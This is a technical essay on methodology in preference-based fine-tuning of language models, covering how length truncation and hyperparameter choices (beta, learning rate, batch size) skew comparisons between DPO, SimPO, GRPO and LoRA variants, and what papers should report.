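Suppose a preference pair has a 600-token prompt, a 700-token chosen response and a 300-token rejected response, with the end token included in each response. The prompt and chosen response total 1,300 tokens, and the prompt and rejected response total 900. If the limit is 1,024 tokens and the software keeps the start of each sequence, it removes the last 276 tokens of the chosen response, leaving 424, and keeps all of the rejected response.

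Another backbone's tokeniser might produce 20 per cent more tokens from the same text. The prompt then takes up 720 tokens and the responses 840 and 360, so both sequences exceed the 1,024-token limit. Truncation leaves each response with 304 tokens and no end token, although one was originally more than twice as long as the other. With this tokeniser, 1,024 tokens hold only as much text as 853 did before.

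| Rule at 1,024 tokens | Prompt kept with chosen / rejected | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the start | 600 / 600 | 424 of 700 | 300 of 300 |
| Keep the start, 20% more tokens | 720 / 720 | 304 of 840 | 304 of 360 |
| Keep the end | 324 / 600 | 700 of 700 | 300 of 300 |
| Keep the end, prompt limit of 512 | 324 / 512 | 700 of 700 | 300 of 300 |
| Drop overlong pairs | none | none | none |

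Keeping the end of the sequence preserves the responses but cuts the start of the prompt. The model then reads the chosen response after the last 324 tokens of the prompt and the rejected one after all 600, so it compares responses to two different prompts. The missing part could include the system message or the question. Dropping the pair avoids truncated examples but shifts the dataset towards short texts.

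Libraries handle overlong sequences differently. In *Remove truncation_mode from DPO*, the TRL developer albertvillanova (2026) proposed that TRL always keep the start, and a colleague compared the rules in other libraries. Torchtune keeps the start by default, LLaMA-Factory mostly does, and Axolotl drops overlong preference pairs. OpenRLHF cuts the text and then forces the last token to be an end token. In the example, that would put an end token in the middle of the chosen response, probably mid-sentence, and SFT on that text would train the model to stop there.

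### How truncation changes the two losses

DPO sums log-probabilities over the tokens in each response, so truncation removes part of the sum. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01 over the reference model. A full 700-token chosen response then gains 7.0 and a full 300-token rejected response gains 3.0, which gives a loss of 0.513 at a beta of 0.1. If truncation leaves only 424 tokens of the chosen response, its gain falls to 4.24 and the loss rises to 0.633. If both responses had 304 tokens, the gains would cancel and the loss would be 0.693, the same as before training.

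The lower loss with whole responses comes entirely from their lengths. Truncation removes some of that length effect, which may help DPO, but it also removes text that the annotator saw. If the chosen response won because of a correct final answer at token 650, and truncation removes that answer, the model cannot learn from it.

SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so truncation changes the average if the removed tokens differ from the rest, as they usually do. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the first tokens of a response have much lower log-probabilities than later ones, because the model has less text to go on. Suppose the first 424 tokens of the chosen response average −1.0 and the other 276 average −0.7. The whole response then averages −0.88, but the truncated one averages −1.0. If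 the rejected response averages −1.1, truncation reduces the margin from 0.22 to 0.10. With a target of 0.2, the same model would meet the target on the full pair but miss it on the truncated one. Each remaining token also has 65 per cent more weight in the average.

Losing an end token to truncation can affect response length. In the first case above, only the rejected response still has its end token. DPO can therefore make the model less likely to stop where the rejected response stops, without training it to stop at the end of the chosen one. If the chosen responses in a dataset are usually longer, a low limit will remove the end token from only the chosen response in many pairs, which could make the trained model long-winded.

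### Training on truncated preference data

Xiao and colleagues wanted preference training to focus on the start of a response, since early tokens influence all later ones. Their method, POET, cuts the longer response of each pair to the length of the shorter one and then applies DPO or SimPO as usual. To test whether shorter text alone would help, they also cut every response to a percentage of its original length. This test used a Mistral 7B SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback. The scores are length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

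| Method | Lengths before the cut | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept | 100% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | original | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| DPO | equal within each pair | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| SimPO | original | 12.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| SimPO | equal within each pair | 19.9 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

When response lengths were not equalised, DPO scored lowest if trained on full responses. Equalising the lengths, with no further truncation, raised its score by 11.8 points. Equalising also raised SimPO's score by 4.2 points, but truncating responses by a percentage without equalising them only lowered it.

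DeepSeek-V3 was the judge instead of the usual GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores can be compared with each other but not with those in other papers. Xiao and colleagues used the hyperparameters of Meng and colleagues, who had reported 15.1 for DPO and 21.5 for SimPO with this backbone. Each cell holds a single score. As the share of text rises from 50 to 100 per cent, SimPO's score drops from 17.0 to 11.9 and then climbs to 20.0. It is hard to see why length would cause this, so some of these scores may be off by several points.

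POET's 11.8-point gain for DPO is probably too large to be chance, but early tokens may explain less of it than Xiao and colleagues suggest. They also tested SamPO, an older method that removes the effect of length by computing the loss on a random subset of tokens. SamPO doesn't favour the start of a response, yet it raised DPO from 12.9 to 22.4, four fifths of the gain from POET. SimPO, which already averages over tokens, scored 19.6 with SamPO and 20.0 without. Most of DPO's gain therefore seems to come from removing the effect of length on its sum over tokens. That can't explain why POET also helped SimPO, where early tokens may well matter.

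The effect was even larger in a test of safety training. Xiao and colleagues trained models with DPO on pairs in which the safer response was chosen, then gave them 500 harmful instructions. Cutting the responses in each pair to equal length raised the share of safe responses from 45.2 to 82.1 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 78.3 to 87.3 per cent for Llama 3 8B. A refusal is usually clear from the first few words, so truncating the rest loses little. Xiao and colleagues warn that POET may not apply to mathematics, where the final answer comes last.

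POET did not improve every result. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 65.9 to 70.4 per cent but lowered its score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical questions, from 36.3 to 29.1. It also lowered SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.8 points when a weaker reward model had labelled the training pairs.

A month earlier, *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu et al., 2025) had also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on truncated responses, using Skywork, a dataset of about 80,000 pairs. A GPT-4o judge gave these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

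| Before DPO | 100% kept | 50% kept | 40% kept | 33% kept | 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.45 | 24.90 | 25.19 | 24.85 | 23.51 | 21.13 |

Training on the first half of each response worked as well as training on the whole, since the difference of 0.3 points on 805 questions is too small to be meaningful. With only the first quarter, DPO produced no improvement. In the Mistral experiment, by contrast, training on the first quarter gave a slightly better model than training on the whole. Both studies indicate that much of the preference signal is near the start of the responses, but they don't establish a percentage that is safe to cut.

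Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the truncated data and scored them on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Training on 40 per cent of each Skywork response gave a total score of 76.4, against 75.9 for whole responses. But the chat score fell from 80.7 to 70.4, while the reasoning score rose from 70.4 to 81.0, so a steady overall score is poor evidence that a length limit did no harm. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, the same cut lowered the reasoning score from 70.6 to 66.8.

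To test whether the pattern was limited to model-written text, Qi and colleagues repeated the reward-model experiment with human-written responses. The total was 70.1 with whole responses, 70.6 with half and 67.1 with a quarter, so human-written responses also differ early. They do not recommend truncation as a training method, and warn that it may raise benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people value.

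Both studies cut every response by a percentage, which preserves the ratio between their lengths. A limit in tokens shortens only the long responses, so it makes the lengths more equal. In the example with the second tokeniser, both responses ended up with 304 tokens, so the limit had much the same effect as POET. Hugging Face's DPO trainer has a named setting that does something very close to POET. When `ld_alpha` is 0, the loss excludes all tokens beyond the length of the shorter response. A team that uses this setting will presumably report it as part of the method, but a team may not realise that its low length limit has had a similar effect.

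### What "default settings" meant in TRL

Many teams train with TRL and keep its default lengths. In an older edition of Hugging Face's documentation for the TRL DPO trainer, the defaults were a total limit of 1,024 tokens, a prompt limit of 512, and truncation that kept the end of an overlong sequence. In a later edition, Hugging Face listed the same defaults but announced that version 0.29.0 would remove the prompt limit. In the newest edition, written when 1.10.0 was the latest stable version, there is no prompt limit and truncation keeps the start of the sequence.

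| Edition | Total limit | Prompt limit | End kept | What remains of the chosen sequence in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1,024 | 512 | end | 324 prompt tokens, 700 response tokens |
| Shortly before 0.29.0 | 1,024 | 512, due for removal | end | 324 prompt tokens, 700 response tokens |
| Newest | 1,024 | none | start | 600 prompt tokens, 424 response tokens |

The total limit is 1,024 tokens in all three editions. Two teams could therefore both truthfully report "TRL defaults, maximum length 1,024" even if one trained on half the prompt and the whole response, and the other on the whole prompt and 60 per cent of the response.

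In March 2026, albertvillanova proposed removing TRL's setting for which end of an overlong example to keep, and an automated code review flagged that this could change the inputs and results of existing runs. The developers kept the setting at first, partly because they might later add an option to drop overlong examples. They have since deprecated the option to keep the end and plan to remove it in version 2.0.0.

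Hugging Face now advises users to filter or shorten overlong prompts before passing the dataset to the trainer. This makes reproduction easier, because a team can publish the processed dataset for others to train on. But this step no longer appears in the training configuration, so a reader with only that file won't know it happened.

The version number matters more when a comparison includes newer methods. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* places DPO in the stable part of the library and ORPO in an experimental part that changes faster. A paper should therefore give the library, its version and the length settings.

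### One budget for every method

Researchers usually give every method the same limit, as Meng and colleagues did with 2,048 tokens. All methods then train on the same text, so none gains an advantage from including the ends of answers that are cut off for the others. Longer sequences take up more activation memory, so a shared limit also keeps hardware needs similar. The number of training tokens is the same too, which keeps the operation counts comparable.

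Using the same limit achieves this only if the methods also handle longer examples in the same way. TRL offers packing for SFT but not for DPO. Its default packing strategy discards tokens beyond the limit, while another splits long examples into pieces and keeps every token. If a team set a limit of 1,024 for both methods and used the second strategy for SFT and the current defaults for DPO, SFT would train on all 700 tokens of the chosen response in the example and DPO on only 424. SFT would train on the last 276 tokens as a separate piece, without the prompt or the earlier part of the response as context.

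A low limit may suit one method better than another, even when both get the same text. The POET paper allows a rough test of this, because it cut responses by percentage and gave SimPO and DPO the same text each time. SimPO beat DPO by 7.1 points with whole responses, but DPO led by 4.3 points with 75 per cent of each response, by 0.2 with 50 per cent and by 1.6 with 25 per cent.

One would expect this if truncation removes some of the length effect that harms DPO, while SimPO has less to gain. Xiao and colleagues' results with D²PO are also consistent with this explanation. D²PO gives each token 2 per cent less weight than the one before, so tokens after about the 200th hardly count. It raised DPO's score from 12.9 to 15.1 but lowered SimPO's from 20.0 to 12.5.

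The evidence comes from only one backbone and apparently one run per setting, and DPO's widest lead is due to SimPO's low score at 75 per cent. The hyperparameters were also chosen for nearly complete responses, and SimPO's target margin might need a different value for shorter ones. The objection is too plausible to dismiss, but nobody could use these numbers to correct a published ranking.

When comparing methods that learn from a fixed dataset, it is best to use a shared length limit high enough to truncate very few examples, so that truncation hardly favours any method. If the available GPU cannot hold such long sequences, dropping the overlong pairs for every method at least leaves the remaining ones intact, but the claim should then cover only short examples. With several backbones, it is better to select the pairs once, using the tokeniser that produces the most tokens, so that every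 backbone trains on the same examples.

### Limits on generated text

A shared limit is harder to justify in online training, because the model writes the training text and the limit affects its reward. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a mathematics problem. Eight would reach the correct answer, four within 2,000 tokens and four only after 6,000. The eight wrong responses are all short. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in its original form, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

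| Generation limit | Short correct responses | Long correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4,096 tokens | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A limit of 4,096 tokens cuts off the four long solutions before they reach an answer, so they receive a reward of 0. Training then makes them less likely, just as if they were wrong. This favors short reasoning, and a model that needs long reasoning for hard problems will lose some of its ability to solve them. DPO with the same limit would not have this effect if its dataset held only written solutions of a few hundred tokens.

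The outcome also depends on how the software handles a response that reaches the limit. The software can score the response like any other, which usually means a reward of 0 because there is no final answer. It can also apply a fixed penalty, like the −1 that Huang and colleagues used for unfinished summaries, or leave the response out of the loss. In the example, if the four unfinished solutions were left out, training would no longer discourage them, but it would not reinforce them either. A paper on online training should state this rule next to the limit.

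Giving DPO and GRPO the same limit would often be impractical. Hugging Face's GRPO configuration based on DeepSeek-R1 combines a limit of 32,768 tokens with 16 responses per prompt, so a single prompt can produce 524,288 tokens. A DPO pair at TRL's default limit has at most 2,048 tokens, counting the prompt twice. It makes more sense to choose a suitable limit for each method and compare the methods at equal GPU-hours, which accounts for the extra compute a longer limit uses.

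In evaluation, by contrast, all models should have the same generation limit, and it should be generous. Preference training often makes answers longer, so a limit that the starting model never reaches could cut off the trained model's answers. In the POET paper, the Mistral model's answers were 1.9 times as long after SimPO as before it. If 10 per cent of a model's answers to mathematics problems reach the limit and half of those would have been correct, the score is 5 points too low, which is more than the margin between many methods. Answers also reach the limit when a fault in training stops a model from producing its end token, as in the distillation experiments by Yang and colleagues, but in that case a higher limit would not help.

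### Measuring what the limit removed

Readers can't tell from the limit alone how much text was cut, because that depends on the dataset and the tokeniser. Software can count this in a minute before training starts. For preference data, the counts should be separate for prompts, chosen responses and rejected responses. If a limit cuts 12 per cent of the chosen responses and 5 per cent of the rejected ones, a combined figure of 8.5 per cent hides the imbalance that matters most for DPO. It also helps to report the number of responses without an end token and the share of all response tokens removed, since losing 10 tokens is different from losing 1,000. For online training and evaluation, papers should report the share of responses that reached the generation limit for each method. The training figure should cover the whole run, because responses may grow longer as training goes on.

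If these shares are more than a few per cent, the surest check is to repeat the main comparison at a second limit, which often takes little extra compute. In the example with 60,000 pairs and an average of 500 tokens per sequence, suppose that a limit of 1,024 cuts one sequence in ten and that the cut sequences would otherwise have 1,500 tokens. Raising the limit to 2,048 then adds about 48 tokens to the average sequence, or 10 per cent to the computation. This adds about a quarter of an hour to the DPO run of 2.7 GPU-hours on an H100. Peak memory rises more, because it depends on the longest sequences in a batch, but a smaller micro-batch with more accumulation steps can offset this without changing the preference losses.

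If the same method wins at both limits by a similar margin, truncation probably did not decide the result. If the order changes, the paper should report both results, because readers may train on longer or shorter text. A changed order may also mean that one method's beta or learning rate suited only the first limit, so the team should retune these hyperparameters at the second limit before drawing conclusions about the methods.

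## Identical hyperparameters or separately tuned ones

Some researchers think a comparison is unfair if they retune beta or the learning rate for each method, because the settings then differ, while others think it is unfair if they don't.

One option is to train every method with the same learning rate, beta, batch size and other hyperparameters, so that only the loss differs. This tests what happens when someone swaps the loss in an existing recipe. It shows which method is better only if each hyperparameter has the same effect in every method and the shared values don't suit one method better than the others.

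The other idea is equal tuning, which means searching for good hyperparameters for each method with similar effort and then comparing the best runs. This tests which method produces the better model when well tuned, provided the search covers good values for every method. The result is useful mainly to readers who will tune their own runs.

Identical hyperparameters make most sense when all runs use the same loss. Djuhera and colleagues held all training parameters constant to compare preference datasets, so beta had the same meaning for each dataset. The shared values may still have favoured one of them. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on two preference datasets and found that good DPO settings for one did not reliably work for the other.

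Identical hyperparameters are much harder to defend when the methods have different losses. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* instead tuned the methods equally, testing at least six betas for each method and four learning rates for each beta.

### The same beta in different units

Length-normalised DPO divides the gain of each response by its number of tokens. If both responses in a pair have $L$ tokens, the quantity inside the loss is

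$$\beta\left[\frac{g_\theta(y_w)}{L}-\frac{g_\theta(y_l)}{L}\right]=\frac{\beta}{L}\,\big[g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

so a beta of $\beta$ here acts like $\beta/L$ in standard DPO. *SmolTulu* (2024), which follows the Tülu 3 recipe, uses a beta of 5 with this loss. For responses of 300 tokens, that is equivalent to $5/300\approx0.017$ on the summed scale. Standard DPO often uses 0.1, as in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). The 5 looks fifty times larger than 0.1 but acts like a value six times smaller.

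The conversion depends on response length, because beta is divided by the number of tokens. A beta of 5 corresponds to a standard DPO beta of 0.1 for 50-token responses and 0.005 for 1,000-token ones. If the two responses in a pair have different lengths, no single standard DPO beta is equivalent.

To see what the difference does in training, let $\Delta$ be the gain of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, gives the slope of the standard DPO loss as

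$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\Delta}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair. Suppose $\Delta$ has reached 60, or 0.2 per token for 300-token responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor has fallen to 0.0025, so the pair hardly affects training. With $\beta = 0.017$, it is still 0.27, more than half its initial value, so training keeps increasing $\Delta$.

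Copying a beta from one loss to another can make a method fail. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), which introduced SamPO, reports a shared beta of 0.1 for the DPO variants it compares, on the grounds that they all derive from DPO. The exception was SimPO, whose performance collapsed with a beta of 0.1 and three epochs. It ran with a beta of 2.5 and one epoch instead, so it also made fewer passes through the data.

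The same coefficient value can also have different effects in different losses. IPO, another preference loss, minimises $(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\tau})^2$, where $\tau$ is its coefficient. *GAW-PO* (2026) sets $\tau$ to 0.1 to match DPO's beta, because the IPO paper gives no recipe for language models. In IPO, this value sets a target of 5 for $\Delta$, and training pushes $\Delta$ back down if it exceeds 5. DPO with a beta of 0.1 has no target, and when $\Delta$ is 5 it still pushes the responses apart with 76 per cent of its initial strength.

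Beta also acts partly as a learning rate. At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero and the slope is $-\beta/2$, so halving beta halves the gradient. Kruzhilov confirmed this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the ratio of the initial gradient to beta stayed constant to within about 2 per cent as beta varied 20-fold. These runs used plain gradient descent, where a smaller gradient means a smaller step. The model moved further from the reference at a beta of 0.002 than at 0.01, as researchers usually expect when beta is lowered, but at still lower values it stayed close to the reference because the steps were too small.

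AdamW largely hides this effect because it rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, though Kruzhilov still found it at very small betas. The effect is one reason to search beta and the learning rate together. Choosing beta by the lowest DPO loss is also unreliable, because the same $\Delta$ of 10 gives a loss of 0.31 with a beta of 0.1 and 0.64 with a beta of 0.01.

The best learning rate can differ between losses too. On all three models in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate selected for N-DPO, the paper's normalised variant of DPO, was about three times the rate for DPO. SimPO's rate equalled DPO's on two models and was a third of it on the other.

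### Why two LoRA variants both appeared to win

The best-documented cases of shared settings distorting a comparison come from research on LoRA. Standard LoRA starts one of its two added matrices at random values and the other at zero, so that together they change nothing at first. PiSSA and MiLoRA instead break each pretrained weight matrix into components ordered by strength and start the added matrices from some of them. PiSSA trains the strongest components and MiLoRA the weakest, yet both papers reported improvements over standard LoRA on seemingly identical benchmarks.

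Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, traced the contradiction to batch size. They trained Llama-2-7B for one epoch on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and tested it on GSM8K. They searched learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-3}$ for each of nine batch sizes and averaged the results over three seeds. Running this search for one method at all nine sizes took about 1,058 GPU-hours on RTX 6000 Ada cards, which helps explain why few teams run such searches.

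PiSSA was more accurate than MiLoRA with large batches but less accurate with small ones. The original MiLoRA paper had used smaller batches than the PiSSA paper. Changing the batch size alone could shift accuracy by more than 10 per cent, and standard LoRA at its best batch size beat both variants. Each paper's results could therefore be correct and its conclusion still too general.

Because larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, Lee and Lee also trained for a fixed 200 updates at each batch size. Accuracy then rose with batch size before levelling off. They conclude that too few updates explain part of the decline with large batches in the main experiment.

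The fixed-update runs do not isolate the effect of batch size either, because 200 updates use 3,200 examples at batch size 16 but 102,400 at batch size 512. Unlike the main results, these runs are not averaged over three seeds, and Lee and Lee draw no conclusion from them about how PiSSA and MiLoRA rank. For a team with a fixed dataset, the one-epoch experiment is more relevant.

### Ten LoRA methods at their best learning rates

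Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared standard LoRA with nine variants on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, though they tested all nine only on the smaller models. They tried learning rates over a roughly thousandfold range, with four values per factor of ten. Once each method had a suitable learning rate, the best scores were within 1 to 2 per cent of each other. On Qwen3-0.6B, the accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other, although PiSSA's best learning rate was a tenth of standard LoRA's.

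Their results for Gemma-3-1B on mathematics show that the choice of a single rate can determine the winner. The table gives accuracy (%) at a batch size of 64, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | Standard LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | 9.1 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| $1.1\times10^{-4}$ | 15.7 | 17.4 | 19.5 |
| $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | 17.5 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| $3.6\times10^{-4}$ | 19.7 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
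| $6.3\times10^{-4}$ | 20.5 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
| $1.1\times10^{-3}$ | 19.8 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| $2.0\times10^{-3}$ | 13.3 | 13.7 | 9.6 |

A team that used a learning rate of $1.1\times10^{-4}$ for every method would report that PiSSA beat standard LoRA by 3.9 points. At ten times that rate, standard LoRA would win by 4.3 points. When each method uses its best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

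Lee, Ko and colleagues explain the different learning rates by the curvature of the loss, which they measure with the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose that the loss along one direction is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to

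$$w-\eta\lambda w=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature $\lambda$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. The learning rate must therefore stay below 0.2 when the curvature is 10, and below 0.02 when it is 100.

At the start of training on Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA's curvature was about ten times that of standard LoRA, which matches its tenfold lower learning rate. Two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, had curvature up to 100 times higher, but their best learning rate was only 18 times lower. Curvature therefore predicts the direction of the change in learning rate, but not always its size. Lee and Lee object that curvature at the start cannot account for what happens later in training, and that scaling rules for plain gradient descent do not reliably apply to Adam.

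He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached a similar result with 20 variants and eight learning rates. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with one seed per run. At the lowest rate, $10^{-6}$, LoRA-GA scored 64.1 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 52.8 for standard LoRA. At $10^{-4}$, standard LoRA reached 75.5, and the best variant beat it by only 0.08 points.

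Tuning does not always erase the differences. Lee, Ko and colleagues point out that LoRA-One, a variant they did not test, was reported to gain about 2 per cent with a thorough learning-rate search.

### An audit of 64 papers

Lee, Ko and colleagues also checked how often earlier papers had tuned their baselines. They collected 64 papers that proposed a LoRA variant and compared it with standard LoRA on decoder-only models. Of these, 54 had appeared at major conferences or in journals, and the rest were widely cited or recent preprints. They counted a paper as tuning the learning rate or batch size only if it tried at least three values for standard LoRA, since some teams tune only their own method.

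By this standard, 46 of the 64 papers used a fixed learning rate, including some that had tried two, such as the paper that introduced LoRA-GA. Only two papers had tuned the batch size, and only one had varied the learning rate, batch size and rank. Most of these papers therefore could not rule out a poorly set baseline, though the audit does not show that the reported gains were false.

### Whether learning rate or batch size matters more

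The two LoRA studies disagree about which setting deserves more attention. Lee, Ko and colleagues argue for the learning rate. With PiSSA on Gemma-3-1B, trying three batch sizes at a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ gave at most 16.1 per cent, whereas tuning the rate at any of those batch sizes gave about 20.6. But $2\times10^{-5}$ is a poor rate for PiSSA, and trying the same batch sizes at $2\times10^{-4}$ would also have found the 20.7 in the table. The example shows that a bad learning rate does more harm than any of the three batch sizes.

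The results are easier to reconcile. Lee, Ko and colleagues found that for batch sizes of 16 to 128, adjusting the learning rate made up for most of the change in batch size. At 256 and above, accuracy fell for both standard LoRA and PiSSA even with the best learning rate. Their results also show a trace of the reversal that Lee and Lee found. PiSSA and MiLoRA tied at a batch size of 16, and PiSSA led by 0.7 points at 128, though a gap that small could be chance.

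He and colleagues found that a batch size of 256 lowered standard LoRA's accuracy from 72.7 to 65.3 per cent but hardly affected LoRA-GA. They kept the learning rate at $5\times10^{-5}$, so some of that drop may come from a rate too low for the larger batch.

### From LoRA variants to preference losses

Using the same hyperparameters for every method can create a ranking among preference losses, just as it can among LoRA variants. Mahadik and colleagues compared 16 combinations of learning rate and beta for DPO on Qwen3-4B and found that the best and worst were 295 Elo points apart. With that gap, the better model would win about 84.5 per cent of direct comparisons. DPO's whole improvement over the SFT checkpoint was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below that checkpoint. A new method could therefore beat a poorly tuned DPO run by a wide margin without being any better than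 a well-tuned one.

The finding that LoRA variants reach nearly the same best scores does not extend to DPO, SimPO and IPO. The LoRA variants in these studies minimise the same loss on the same data. They differ in where they start, how they arrange the added weights or how they update them, so their similar accuracy after good tuning is unsurprising. DPO, SimPO and IPO minimise different losses, so their ideal models differ even with perfect tuning. Tuning each method separately may narrow or widen the gap between them.

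The best settings can also depend on the kind of test. The LoRA studies mostly scored mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong, but researchers usually judge preference-trained models on chat as well. For Qwen3-4B, Mahadik and colleagues found that a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ gave the best combined score on chat benchmarks, while $2\times10^{-6}$ was best on a group of fixed tests such as mathematics and commonsense questions, both with a beta of 0.01. A paper that calls its baselines "tuned" therefore needs to name the benchmark used for tuning.

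Tuning hyperparameters on a smaller model to save compute is riskier for DPO than the LoRA results suggest. Lee and Lee found that batch size had a similar effect at 7 and 13 billion parameters, though the effect changed with dataset size. In the DPO experiments, the ranking of settings could change sharply even between neighbouring model sizes. Those experiments did not test other preference losses, such as SimPO or IPO, which may or may not be equally sensitive.

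### Sharing some settings and tuning the rest

Many teams, including Meng and colleagues for SimPO, combine the two approaches. They use the same batch size, number of epochs and length limit for every method, and tune the learning rate and coefficients such as beta separately for each. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, did the same but first checked the shared values by trying batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and one to three epochs. Jiang reports that a batch size of 128 and a single epoch worked best for every method. Jiang then searched over four learning rates and the relevant coefficients for each method, with the same candidate betas for DPO and SimPO as in the SimPO paper.

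For losses that learn from a fixed dataset, the best general approach is to share the settings that determine how much text each method trains on and how many updates it makes, and to tune beta and the learning rate separately for each loss. The amount of text and the number of updates mean the same thing for every loss, but the meaning of beta varies, and a learning rate that suits one loss may be too high or too low for another.

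The approach assumes that tuning the learning rate can make up for a batch size that suits one method less well. In the LoRA experiments on 100,000 examples, it largely did at a batch size of 128 (781 updates) but not at 256 (391 updates). With 60,000 preference pairs, a batch size of 128 gives 469 updates, closer to the number at which LoRA had begun to lose accuracy. This doesn't prove there is a problem, because preference losses may need fewer updates than SFT, but it makes a check like Jiang's worthwhile. If one method wins by only about a point, the team could repeat the comparison at a second batch size, with a new learning-rate search for each method.

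Tuning also has to continue equally for all the methods. While developing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Only the length-normalised version improved on the starting checkpoint overall, so they tuned only that one further. This was a sensible way to build a good model with limited compute, but it is weaker evidence for comparing the losses, because DPO or SimPO might also have improved with more tuning.

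### When practitioners use the defaults

Many practitioners never run a hyperparameter search, so a comparison of carefully tuned methods may not predict the results they will get. A realistic test for them would run each method with its own recommended settings rather than identical values, since someone who switches from DPO to SimPO would normally copy SimPO's recommended beta as well.

Recommended settings do not always work on a new model or dataset. *GAW-PO* took SimPO's beta and target margin from its official code, but the model did not learn at the published learning rate of $10^{-6}$. *GAW-PO* therefore raised the rate to $2\times10^{-6}$, the value it used for most of the other baselines. A practitioner would probably make the same change, but a rate at which the model learns may still be far from the best one.

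Defaults also vary between papers. *GAW-PO* and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* both use a beta of 0.1 for DPO, but *GAW-PO*'s learning rate is four times higher. The best runs on Qwen3-4B had a beta of 0.01, a tenth of this common default.

For people who will not tune hyperparameters, a method that still works reasonably well with poor settings may be better than one with a slightly higher best score. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) recommends SimPO as a starting point over DPO and length-normalised DPO, mainly because its results depended less on the hyperparameters. DPO performed better with lower betas, but its results also varied more.

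In the Gemma experiments, Lee, Ko and colleagues marked every combination of learning rate and batch size that reached at least 18.5 per cent, about 90 per cent of the best score. Of 36 combinations, PiSSA reached that level in 11, MiLoRA in 9 and standard LoRA in 8. PiSSA thus has a small advantage for someone who guesses the settings, even though its best score is practically the same. Readers can see this only if a paper publishes the results of the whole search, which takes almost no extra work once the runs are complete.

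## Reporting the hyperparameter search

Most papers give the learning rate and beta of the run they report. Readers can repeat the run with these values, but they cannot judge how much the hyperparameter search raised the score. A DPO baseline with a beta of 0.1 could be the best of thirty runs or the only one the team tried.

To judge that, readers need the range for each hyperparameter, the number of trials for each method, the search method, the metric and data used to select the final values, and the stopping rule. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) examined 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing. It found that 74 per cent gave at least some of the selected values, but only 14 per cent gave the search strategy, 10 per cent the number of trials and 8 per cent the ranges. The survey predates preference learning, but the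 more recent audit of LoRA papers also found little sign of careful tuning.

### What the ranges and trial counts reveal

Reporting the search ranges lets readers see whether the best setting was at the edge of a range. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports a random search for SimPO over betas of 1, 2 and 2.5 and gammas of 1.0 and 1.6. On both backbones, the best setting was a beta of 1 and a gamma of 1.0, the lowest values searched. Even lower values may have scored better. When this happens to a baseline, the comparison may understate its performance.

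Trial counts matter because the best of many runs tends to beat the best of a few. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* lists three betas and three learning rates to search for DPO on each model, which makes nine combinations. The paper's own variant, N-DPO, has a third coefficient with five values, which makes 45. If the two methods were equally good and their trial scores followed the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 45 would beat the best of nine by about 0.7 points on average.

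Cutting N-DPO to nine trials would not obviously be fairer, since those trials would have to cover three hyperparameters instead of two. Years of experience have also narrowed the search ranges for older methods, and that advantage can't be counted in trials. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule makes such comparisons fair, and they ask researchers to report the search they ran, whatever its size.

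The search method determines how well others can repeat the search. A grid search runs every combination of a few chosen values, and a random search draws each trial independently from stated ranges. Adaptive methods use earlier results to pick the next trial. A researcher who adjusts settings by hand also uses earlier results, but manual search is the hardest to repeat because another person would make different choices.

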